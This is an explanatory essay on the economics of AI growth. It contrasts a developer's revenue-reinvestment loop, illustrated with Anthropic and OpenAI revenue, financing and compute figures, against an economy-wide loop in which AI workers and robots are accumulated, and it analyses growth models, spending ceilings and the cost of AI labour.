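# Reinvesting an AI developer's revenue versus reinvesting the output of an automated economy

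## Two ways AI output can pay for more AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run models. Compute is expensive, and there are two ways to use the output of existing AI systems to get more of it. In the revenue loop, a developer sells AI services, spends the proceeds on compute, builds a better model and sells more. The economy-wide loop would run in an economy where AI systems and robots did most of the work. Part of their output would go into more chips, machines and AI workers, which would then produce even more.

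The revenue loop is already operating. The economy-wide loop mostly isn't, and economists disagree about how capable AI would have to be to start it and how fast the economy would then grow. Much of the writing on AI and growth is about a third loop, in which AI systems do research on AI itself. That research can strengthen both of the other loops, since a better program gets more work out of the same chip. But the research loop reinvests knowledge, while the revenue loop reinvests money and the economy-wide loop reinvests goods.

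### The revenue loop

An AI developer's revenue comes from customers, such as a software firm that pays Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for help with writing code. The firm gets its money from its own customers, who got theirs from wages and profits earned mostly outside the AI industry. The buyer's budget and the value of the AI's work to the buyer limit how much the buyer will pay. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $105 billion in August 2026, or roughly a thousandth of the world economy.

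Next, the developer pays for compute, which a long chain of other companies supplies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host most of it, according to Catalyst's *Follow the Money*; Nvidia's chips dominate it, and TSMC manufactures more than 90% of all AI chips. Builders and power companies are also part of the chain. The limit at this step is physical, because a chip factory or power station takes time to build no matter who pays.

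Investors also supply money at this point, as an advance on sales they expect later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion and committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute. Future customers or further investors will have to cover most of that commitment.

Then the developer uses the compute to make better AI. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Todd argues that doubling the chips that run models lets about twice as many copies work, and doubling the chips that train them makes each copy more capable, so revenue could more than double. Todd's rough figures are consistent with this. Leading companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. But new customers and new products also raise revenue, so these figures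 don't show how much of the growth compute caused. This step depends on more compute continuing to make AI more capable.

The developer then sells the better model to its customers, and the loop repeats. Todd also describes how the loop could run down if AI can do only desk work. Everyone may eventually have all the disembodied advice they can use, and an additional chip would then earn less than it costs to make.

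### Money for goods, and the goods themselves

Revenue is a claim on goods that others make. Anthropic can use its revenue to buy chips, for example, but only if TSMC has made them and no other buyer has bid more.

Suppose AI developers double their spending on chips in a year when chip factories can raise output by only half. The developers bid against each other, the price of a chip goes up by a third, and the doubled spending buys one and a half times as many chips. In time, the higher price should attract investment in new factories. But people have to build those factories, using machines and materials that other people make, and while they do, they aren't building something else.

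An economy's output, by contrast, consists of goods and services such as steel, bread, chips and haircuts. To get more machines, an economy has to make them instead of things to consume, and no outside customer has to pay first. (This ignores foreign trade, which doesn't exist for the world as a whole.) Money still determines who gets the goods and whether a factory owner thinks expansion is worthwhile, but money alone can't increase the total amount of goods. An economy can grow only by producing more, whereas a developer can grow much faster than the economy around it for as long as it takes a rising share of everyone's spending.

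### The economy-wide loop

Here the first step is production, in which AI workers and machines make goods. An "AI worker" is a running AI system, with a robot body if the job needs one, that does what a human employee would have done. People still have to do whatever the AI workers can't, and those tasks limit production.

The people who receive the income from these goods then decide how much of it to save, and their savings pay for the next round of investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model three groups of savers: owners of machines, owners of artificial labour, and human workers. In the early stages, automation may still need the workers' savings, and if it cuts their wages too quickly, it can reduce the savings that fund it. The share of income that people save therefore limits reinvestment, and that share depends on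 who earns the income.

Factories turn the invested share into new chips, robots and power plants. In the revenue loop, other companies and their human staff do this work, whereas in the economy-wide loop AI workers do more and more of it. Todd suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might make 100 million to one billion human-sized robots a year after conversion. This is a guess, since nobody has converted them. Construction time, energy and raw materials limit this step, and nobody knows how quickly a full set of chip plants, solar panels and robot factories could build a copy of itself.

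Finally, the new machines and AI workers join the old ones, and the next round of production is larger. Edhan and Hellman call AI labour "labour-like in production but capital-like in accumulation", meaning that it does a worker's job, yet investment can add to its stock as it can with machines.

### Why machines accumulate and people do not

Economists call an input accumulable if reinvesting output increases its stock (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*). Machines are accumulable, but human labour at present is not.

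The standard way to write this down is the Solow model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. Its central equation is

dK/dt = aY − dK

The left side is the change in the capital stock K (machines, buildings, computers) per year. On the right, Y is the year's output, a is the share of it that people invest, and d is the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. The stock grows when new investment exceeds wear. Labour has no such equation because the number of workers is set outside the model and doesn't depend on output.

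A hypothetical economy has machines worth 300 and produces goods worth 100 a year. It invests 20% of its output, and 5% of its machines wear out each year, so it adds 20 and loses 15, for a net gain of 5. If its machines doubled to 600 but its workforce stayed the same, each person would have to run twice as much equipment. In the usual version of the model, where owners of capital earn about a third of all income, output would therefore rise by only 26%. Investment would be about 25 and wear 30, so the stock of machines would shrink. Unless technology improves, growth stops when the stock reaches about 460, where wear equals investment.

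Rich economies have kept growing because technology improved in ways that made each worker more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why innovation tended to take this form. Capital accumulates along with output but labour doesn't, so labour is the scarcer input, and inventions that get more out of it tend to be the most profitable. The scarcity of labour also raised wages, and *The Economics of Transformative AI* credits this scarcity with much of the roughly twentyfold rise in living standards in advanced economies since the Industrial Revolution.

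If AI can replace workers, investment can increase labour as it does machines. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, the stock of AI workers grows each year by the output invested in it, divided by the cost of one AI worker, minus wear. In the earlier made-up economy, doubling the workers along with the machines doubles output to 200, investment to 40 and wear to 30. The stock of machines then grows by 10, the same percentage as at the start, and nothing in the arithmetic stops growth. Some output must go to the AI workers, which slows growth but need not stop it.

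How fast this happens depends on technology. Trammell and Korinek find that if machines can fully replace workers and technology is fixed, output grows at a constant percentage rate, possibly a high one. If the machines also get better at making machines, the growth rate rises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts such a rise, lasting until natural resources ran short. It argues that doubling the industry that makes AI and robots would more than double output, because the larger AI population would find at least some efficiencies.

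### Exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic growth

A good deal of the disagreement is about which kind of growth would result, and one formula covers most of the cases. Let y be output, and let

dy/dt = c\*y^(1+e)

where c and e are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, c\*y^e, and everything hangs on e:

- If e is zero, the growth rate is the constant c. This is exponential growth.
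- If e is below zero, the growth rate falls as output rises.
- If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with output. Any growth with an ever-rising rate is superexponential, and this formula produces the hyperbolic kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth theorists call that date a singularity.

Double exponential growth is faster than exponential growth but slower than hyperbolic growth, and no value of e produces it. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it comes from a different equation, dy/dt = c\*y\*log(y). The growth rate in this equation rises with the logarithm of output, so it keeps rising forever, but output is finite at every date.

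In this numerical comparison, all three start at 3% a year, with e = 1 for the hyperbolic case and output units chosen so that log(y) starts at one for the double exponential.

| Output, as a multiple of the start | Exponential: years elapsed (growth rate) | Double exponential: years elapsed (growth rate) | Hyperbolic, e = 1: years elapsed (growth rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (3%) | 0 (3%) | 0 (3%) |
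| 2 | 23 (3%) | 18 (5%) | 17 (6%) |
| 4 | 46 (3%) | 29 (7%) | 25 (12%) |
| 8 | 69 (3%) | 37 (9%) | 29 (24%) |
| 16 | 92 (3%) | 44 (11%) | 31 (48%) |

Exponential growth doubles output every 23 years indefinitely. In the hyperbolic case, the first doubling takes about 17 years, the next 8 and the third 4. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 33 years, at which point the formula diverges. The superexponential columns would be hard to tell apart in real data for the first decade or two.

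Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. A hyperbolic curve can fit a period of history well and then stop fitting as growth nears some limit, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food.

Ord also has a more specific reason for doubt, which is that a loop takes time to go round once (its "generation time"). The equations above let growth feed back on itself at every instant, but real loops run in steps. If no step can be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity. The hyperbolic case with e = 1, for example, becomes double exponential growth when it runs in steps of fixed length. Ord is writing about AI that improves AI, but the argument should hold at least as well for a loop that passes through chip factories.

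So a rising growth rate is weak evidence of a coming singularity. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continues, the growth is superexponential, but the quantity never reaches infinity.

### Two meanings of "explosive growth"

The literature uses "explosive growth" in two senses. Erdil and Besiroglu use it to mean growth about ten times faster than today's, which they define as world output in a year exceeding its previous peak by more than 30%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use it to mean superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, at any speed. An economy growing at a steady 35% a year would meet only the first definition. If growth instead rose from 3% to 3.1%, then to 3.2%, and continued rising, the economy would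 meet the second definition from the outset but might take generations to meet the first. Two papers can therefore seem to contradict each other about explosive growth when they are using different definitions.

There are four main views on what AI would have to be able to do for the economy-wide loop to take over from the revenue loop (the handover), and on whether growth would then keep accelerating. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Trammell and Korinek, point to AI that can replace human labour across most or all tasks, because output can then buy more labour. Davidson and colleagues find that much less automation might be enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates an older counterargument, that essential tasks left to humans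 will hold back the whole economy however fast the rest improves. Some people doubt that an automated economy could keep growing once its former workers had no wages to spend, an objection that Todd reports and rejects.

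## Why a developer's revenue loop is limited by its customers' spending

An AI developer can earn only what other people spend on its services. This is obvious, but it is enough to show that the revenue loop must eventually slow unless customers' own spending speeds up. Let B be everything that the developer's potential customers spend in a year, on anything at all, and let s be the share of it that goes to the developer. Revenue R is then

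R = s × B

and the percentage growth rates add up:

growth of R = growth of s + growth of B

(For large yearly jumps the growth factors multiply instead, but the conclusion is the same.) The algebra is true by definition and can't show how high s can go. But s is a share, so it can't pass 100%, and in practice it will stop well short because customers also need food, housing and electricity. Once s stops rising, revenue grows exactly as fast as customers' spending. Spending across the world economy has lately grown about 3% a year.

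Better models are a large part of why customers spend a larger share of their budgets on AI, but they don't remove this limit. Once customers spend as large a share as they ever will, a better model can only bring in money they were already spending on the previous one.

The share could also stop rising even as AI becomes more useful. Competition between developers can push the price of AI's work far below its value to the buyer, who then keeps most of the gain. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic lists lower prices as a risk in its S-1, the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

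In this algebra, the limit loosens only if B itself grows faster because AI makes the customers more productive, and in that case the economy-wide loop has begun.

### Six more years of tripling

So far nearly all of the growth has come from s. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026, according to You and Bye. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then grew 3.5 times in about eight months. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

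You and Bye then ask what would happen if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year. Starting at 0.1% of today's world output, it would reach 0.3% after one year, 0.9% after two, then 2.7%, 8%, 24% and 73%. Soon after the sixth year it would equal all of today's world output. They call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They conclude from it that within about six years either the growth slows or AI has reshaped the economy.

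The table starts from a share of 0.1%, triples it each year and holds customers' total spending fixed. Nobody knows at what level the share would stop rising, but at this rate the level hardly affects the date when it stops.

| Share at which growth stops | Years until then |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 6.3 |

If customers will spend up to half of everything they have on AI, the industry will eventually be five times as large as it would be if they stopped at a tenth. But revenue that triples every year would reach the higher limit only a year and a half after the lower one.

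Economic output, as statisticians measure it, leaves out what firms buy from each other to make their products, so an economy's total sales are larger than its output. Because most of Anthropic's sales are to firms, AI revenue could in principle exceed world output. But even if the true ceiling were twice world output, a business that triples every year would reach it less than eight months after its revenue equaled world output.

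Individual customers may reach their spending limits before the world as a whole does. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. A firm that began by spending 0.1% of its budget on Claude and repeated that increase every year would spend 0.9% after one year, 8% after two and 73% after three. New customers can make up for those whose spending levels off, but the number of large firms is limited.

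You and Bye think how long the growth lasts depends on what drives it. Growth can come from diffusion, in which more people take up what AI can already do, and this usually slows after a few years. It can also come from progress in the models, which may open up new uses each time. If each advance leads to a new round of adoption, s can keep rising for longer. But both sources work by raising s, so neither removes the ceiling.

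### Spending before the revenue arrives

The money investors advance can be large compared with a developer's sales. In 2025, for example, investors covered the gap between OpenAI's revenue and its costs. OpenAI's accounts for that year, which a journalist made public and the *Financial Times* verified, put revenue at $13.07 billion and costs at $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

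Anthropic has come closer to covering its costs with its revenue. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *The finances of AI* that in the third quarter of 2026, compute and the infrastructure around it cost Anthropic almost $10 billion. Rijo reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the same quarter. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that its compute spending now grows fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

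One of Anthropic's projects shows how outside money gets ahead of sales. In November 2025, when its run rate was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. The larger part works like this:

1. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, in stages as the equipment arrives.
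2. It buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the chips.
4. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Lenders provided the last $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest portion covered by that promise. Part of the gap reflects the fact that these lenders are repaid last. A further $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing the rent. Epoch concludes that finance probably won't be the first limit on the leading developers' compute.

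Shareholders have been at least as willing. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion from private investors. It raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of its investors also supply its compute, so part of the money returns to them as payment.

All of this lets a developer buy compute several years earlier, but sales must eventually pay for it. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, nearly all of it for compute and the infrastructure around it, according to the amended filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers can often cut their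 use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn quotes Anthropic as saying "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all of the rest spread over 2031 to 2045. Payments between late 2027 and the end of 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, less than one and a half times Anthropic's revenue run rate in October 2026. This comparison leaves out staff and every other cost, but Anthropic could probably meet these commitments with far slower growth than it has had. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

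The same schedule is much too small to sustain the loop's recent growth. At fourfold growth from the third quarter's level, Anthropic's annual compute bill would rise from about $40 billion to about $160 billion in a year, and the company has so far committed to less than half of that for the period. To keep up that pace, it would have to sign larger new contracts each year, relying on revenue it had not yet earned.

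### What a borrowing limit does to growth

If investors' patience had no bounds, a developer could in theory go on buying compute whatever its customers did. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out what happens when it does have bounds. Their model has a stock of capital K, which grows through reinvested profit and outside finance. In simplified notation, their result is

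dK/dt ≤ a\*P(K) − d\*K + b\*(1 − r)\*K

K and d mean the same as in the Solow model, but a is now the fraction of profit that the owners reinvest. P(K) is the most profit that a capital stock of size K can earn. New outside finance per year is at most b times the capital stock, and each dollar raised costs r.

Jafari and colleagues' important assumption is that profit, P(K), is concave in capital, which means that each extra unit of capital adds no more profit than the one before. A concave curve always lies below some straight line, so the whole right-hand side is at most a constant plus a multiple of K. K can therefore grow exponentially but no faster.

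As a hypothetical example, suppose annual profit is at most 30% of capital and the owners reinvest all of it. Each year, 20% of the capital wears out, and investors will add new money worth up to 50% of the capital, of which 10% goes to the costs of raising it. Capital can then grow by at most 30 − 20 + 45 = 55% a year. If investors double the amount they are willing to add, the maximum rises to 100% a year, but the growth rate still can't keep rising past that.

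A borrowing limit rules out only a growth rate that climbs forever. It gives no reason to expect a slowdown, since even growth of 300% a year, the recent pace of Anthropic's compute spending, is exponential.

Even that conclusion depends on the assumptions, and Jafari and colleagues only sketch the proof. The conclusion does not require a positive cost of finance, r, because growth is still exponential when r is zero, though its maximum rate is higher. The assumption that outside money is limited to a fixed multiple of the machines a company has is more doubtful, because shareholders pay for the profits they expect. In May 2026 they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, although it rented most of its chips.

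The concavity assumption is the weakest part of the argument. It covers only how profit changes when the firm adds chips, energy, data and labour at a given level of AI capability. But profit in the model also depends on capability, and more chips are supposed to produce more capable AI. The theorem leaves out this feedback, which is supposed to make the revenue loop powerful. Suppose profit is proportional to capability times the square root of capital, K, so that it is concave in K when capability is fixed. If capability grows in proportion to K, profit grows with K^1.5, and reinvesting it gives hyperbolic growth.

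However capable the AI is, the developer's profit can't exceed its revenue, and its revenue can't exceed its customers' budget, B. Replacing a\*P(K) with B therefore makes the bound hold at every level of capability, as long as B grows no faster than exponentially. In the long run, the argument doesn't need the limit on outside finance either, because developers and their investors together can't put more into new capital each year than the whole world produces. Investors can let a developer grow faster than its customers' budget for a time, but the loop can keep accelerating indefinitely only if the wider economy does too.

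### The spurt of early 2026

An obvious objection is that the loop shows no sign of slowing down, since revenue growth has so far been superexponential. On You and Bye's figures, the two companies' combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year up to August 2026.

The algebra allows this. While s is a thousandth, it can grow at any speed, and its growth can accelerate, but this only makes it reach the ceiling sooner. Still, if the growth rate were trending upward, predictions of a slowdown would deserve less trust, so the figures need a closer look. Anthropic's are the most dramatic. The table shows its run rate at five dates and the yearly growth rate between them, calculated by raising the growth factor to the power of twelve divided by the number of months.

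| Period | Run rate, start to end | Growth factor | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 9 in 12 months | 9-fold |
| January to March 2026 | $9 billion to $30 billion | 3.3 in 3 months | about 120-fold |
| April to July 2026 | $30 billion to $65 billion | 2.2 in 4 months | about 10-fold |
| August to October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion | 1.25 in 3 months | 2.4-fold |

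Anthropic's revenue growth sped up sharply in the first quarter of 2026 and has slowed ever since, and by the autumn it was well below its 2025 pace. Much of the slowdown seems to have come in the spring. The company's run rate had passed $47 billion by some point in May, and from then until the end of July it grew at a pace of roughly four- to sixfold a year. Before the first-quarter spurt, Epoch AI had noted an earlier slowdown, from tenfold a year to sevenfold after July 2025.

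One good month can move the run rate a lot, because Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve times its monthly subscription fees (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Ehsan estimates that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September, which would mean it grew at an annual rate of only 1.7-fold in August and September and almost fivefold in October. The July figure comes from press reports, not from the filing. If the true July figure were $60 billion, the last rate in the table would be 3.3-fold instead of 2.4-fold.

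Revenue in the company's accounts is steadier and follows the same pattern. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Annualised growth fell from about 36-fold between the first and second quarters to less than fivefold between the second and third. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it expects its "revenue growth rate to decline over time".

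The slowdown in the two companies' combined revenue is milder. By You and Bye's rough count, it nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, which was still faster than in 2025. So up to August, the objection holds for growth from one year to the next, but not for growth within 2026. Anthropic's later slowdown doesn't show whether the total also slowed, since OpenAI may have won some customers back.

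Three explanations for this pattern are worth weighing, and they have different consequences for the revenue loop.

Anthropic started far behind OpenAI, and a company can grow very quickly by taking customers from a larger rival, even if customers' total spending on AI doesn't change. This probably explains some of Anthropic's lead in growth, but it can't explain the whole rise in the two companies' combined revenue. OpenAI's run rate also nearly doubled, from about $21 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $40 billion in August, even as Anthropic overtook it. Accounting differences somewhat exaggerate the combined figure. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and OpenAI counts only its own share, so such a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic raises the combined figure without spending more.

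Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision, fit the timing better. You and Bye suggest that these agents became good enough for everyday work around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The spurt began within weeks. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and then slowed to a threefold increase in 2024. On this account, sales rise sharply when a new product crosses some threshold of usefulness, and growth slows once the keenest buyers have signed on. The figures in the table fit that pattern, but they don't show how many more thresholds there are. AI that could do most office work might set off a larger spurt than coding did, and several successive spurts could look like a steadily rising growth rate for years.

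Anthropic's growth may also have slowed because it lacked the compute to serve all its willing customers, in which case the slowdown isn't evidence that customers were running out of money. There are good reasons to think this happened. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the units of text developers use to meter their services, was growing much faster than supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. It would be unlikely to pay more to get compute quickly if its customers were losing interest.

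But the shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. By Kahn's figures, it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. It could have sold more by moving some of that research compute to paying customers. It gave up some immediate revenue to develop better models, which is how the revenue loop is supposed to work.

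Coding agents are probably the main reason for the rise, and a shortage of compute probably explains much of the fall, although a maturing product would produce much the same curve. These causes are not good evidence that the growth rate is on a lasting upward trend, and they don't show that customers' budgets have begun to limit revenue. Revenue a thousandth the size of the world economy is far below most of the ceilings in the earlier table, and the limit on Anthropic in 2026 seems to have been the supply of chips.

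### The room left in the world's supply of compute

The supply of chips limits a developer in the same way that its customers' budget does. A developer's compute is its share of the world's AI compute times the world total, and that share can't rise forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) examines how much further developers' shares can rise.

At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers, including xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and Anthropic probably more than a million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Together the two companies used 15% to 20% of the total. The chips that the leading developers don't use serve smaller developers, run freely available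 models or do other jobs, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

These numbers are rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how Google and Meta divide their chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts the holdings of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, at 1 million to 2.5 million. The world total is also uncertain, because chips take months to install after they are sold. If the delay were longer, only about 12 million chips would have been running, and the leaders' share would be higher.

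OpenAI has been using up the room quickly. It increased its compute about fourfold a year up to 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. To see where this leads, Epoch supposes that the top two developers have 20% of the world's compute, quadruple it every year, and share a world in which the total triples every year. Their share then grows by a third annually:

| Years from now | Share of world compute |
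|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

They pass 80% just before the end of the fifth year, and about nine months later they would need more compute than exists. From then on they can grow only as fast as the world adds chips, which is at most threefold a year in this example. In practice they should reach this limit earlier, because other users will pay to keep some of their chips and several developers are trying to expand at once. If the five leaders together held just under half of the total and all grew fourfold a year, they would need all of it in about two and a half years.

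A developer's revenue is its compute times what it earns per unit of compute, so limits on compute growth also limit revenue growth. If compute can only triple in a year, growing revenue tenfold requires earning more than three times as much per unit of compute. A developer can manage that for a while by moving chips from research to serving customers, running its models more efficiently, or charging more for better models. But it can't keep moving chips from research indefinitely, and its customers' budgets limit how much it can charge.

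Epoch estimates that capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US output. The largest cloud companies, which pay for much of it, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Each dollar also buys roughly 30% more computing power every year, so this growth in spending is enough to expand the world's compute two- to threefold annually. Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year to quadruple compute each year.

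If spending on AI started at 1% of world output and doubled every year, it would reach 32% after five years. The world now invests about a quarter of its output in everything from houses and roads to power stations and machines. If the economy kept growing at its usual pace, spending on AI would by then have displaced all other investment and begun to reduce what people consume.

Money would run short long before that. Capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch's figures from June. Until recently, these companies could pay for new data centres mostly out of what they earned from advertising, software and shopping. To keep increasing their spending at the same rate, they need money from lenders and shareholders, who will expect their return to come from future AI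 customers.

AI would still progress under this limit. Even if capital expenditure stayed level, the stock of chips would grow for years, because new chips would outnumber and outperform the ones they replaced. Chip designers would keep improving their products, and researchers can train better models with the same amount of compute. The revenue loop would continue at a slower pace. Epoch argues that for compute to keep growing fourfold a year once the leading developers have run out of room to expand, AI would have to start speeding up economic growth dramatically.

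## How full automation lets output buy more labour

The case that AI could speed up the whole economy starts from labour, the one major input that reinvestment can't increase today. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) described a small growth model in which machines could take over people's jobs instead of only helping with them, and found that steady growth could easily become ten times faster. In the later paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expensive computers first do the few jobs where their advantage is largest, and wages rise. Eventually computers do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the later paper, output grows 4.3% a year before the change and roughly 40% a year after it, about as fast as computing capacity improves.

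Economists have since worked out what an AI worker would have to cost for this to happen, and what changes if the machines also do research. For their strongest results, they assume full automation, meaning that AI and machines can do every task production needs, and they leave out limits on land, minerals and energy.

### What an AI worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has three equations:

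Y = A L^0.7 K^0.3

dL/dt = usY/c − wear on AI workers

dK/dt = (1 − u)sY − wear on machines

Y is output, L is the number of workers (human or AI) and K is the stock of machines. A measures how productive workers and machines are together. People invest a share s of output, and a fraction u of that investment goes to AI workers. In the second equation, c is the cost of building one AI system that does as much work as one person, and the results depend mostly on its value.

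The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year and has about 165 million workers. Suppose it invested a fifth of one year's output, $6 trillion, in AI workers.

| Cost of one AI worker | AI workers added in a year | Increase in the workforce, before wear |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 300 million | 182% |
| $100,000 | 60 million | 36% |
| $1 million | 6 million | 3.6% |

If an AI worker costs $20,000, the workforce nearly triples, and output roughly doubles even with the same machines. At $1 million, investors might not build AI workers, because they could spend the same money on ordinary machines instead. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the US has about $420,000 of machines and buildings per worker. With that much equipment, an AI worker is the better purchase only if it costs less than about $1 million. The threshold is lower if chips wear out faster than buildings.

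This cutoff tends to rise over time. Trammell and Korinek show that wages rise as machines accumulate and technology improves, while the price of a robot need not rise. So if somebody can build a machine that does all human work at any finite price, it eventually becomes worth building, even if that price never falls.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000. They assume that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and use the 2023 price of computing. This estimate may be too low. By their own numbers, a $30,000 chip does the work of about 1.6 brains and uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, so $15,000 is closer to the price of the chip than to the full cost. But it may also be too high, because they count the AI as one worker although it could work day and night.

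In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) does account for working hours. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing them takes less than a quarter of a brain's worth of continuous computing. One eight-chip server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 people, at roughly $3,300 per person.

Physical work also needs a body, which Erdil and Besiroglu leave out, though they note that an industrial robot for a job like spot welding costs around $100,000. Human-shaped robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but Binder assumes they will cost $30,000 once they are mass-produced, since their parts resemble a car's. At that price, a robot earning $30 an hour and working nearly all the time would pay for itself in about six weeks. On these figures, the body costs several times as much as the computing.

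The biggest uncertainty is how much computing a human-level worker needs. The brain estimate comes from a 2020 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15, c rises to $150,000. Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30% a year would be unlikely in that case at the hardware prices they used. But those prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset a tenfold increase in computing needs in a little over eight years.

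The supply of chips also limits how much labour investors can buy, even at a low price. Trammell and Korinek estimate that all the Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million human-level researchers, if the software were as efficient as the brain. The 300 million workers in the example would need thirty times as many chips. The number of chips has doubled about every ten months, so at that rate it would take roughly four years to reach that level. Investors who tried to buy that many chips in one year would drive the price far above $20,000. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores this effect.

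### Copying alone gives a constant growth rate

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, robots that build robots don't make growth speed up forever if technology stays fixed.

In the long run, growth in the model is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to machines. Each $20,000 AI worker then comes with about $8,600 of machines, making a set that costs $28,600. With the productivity of the US economy in 2019, a set produces about $35,400 a year. If people invest a fifth of that, or $7,100, the number of sets grows by 25% a year before subtracting wear. The growth rate is the same with 200 million sets or 200 billion, because twice as many sets produce twice as much output and cost twice as much to double.

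The growth rate would fall at first. In the opening years, the economy has far more than $8,600 of machines per worker, so each new AI worker is unusually productive. As AI workers multiply faster than machines, this advantage fades and growth settles at its long-run rate.

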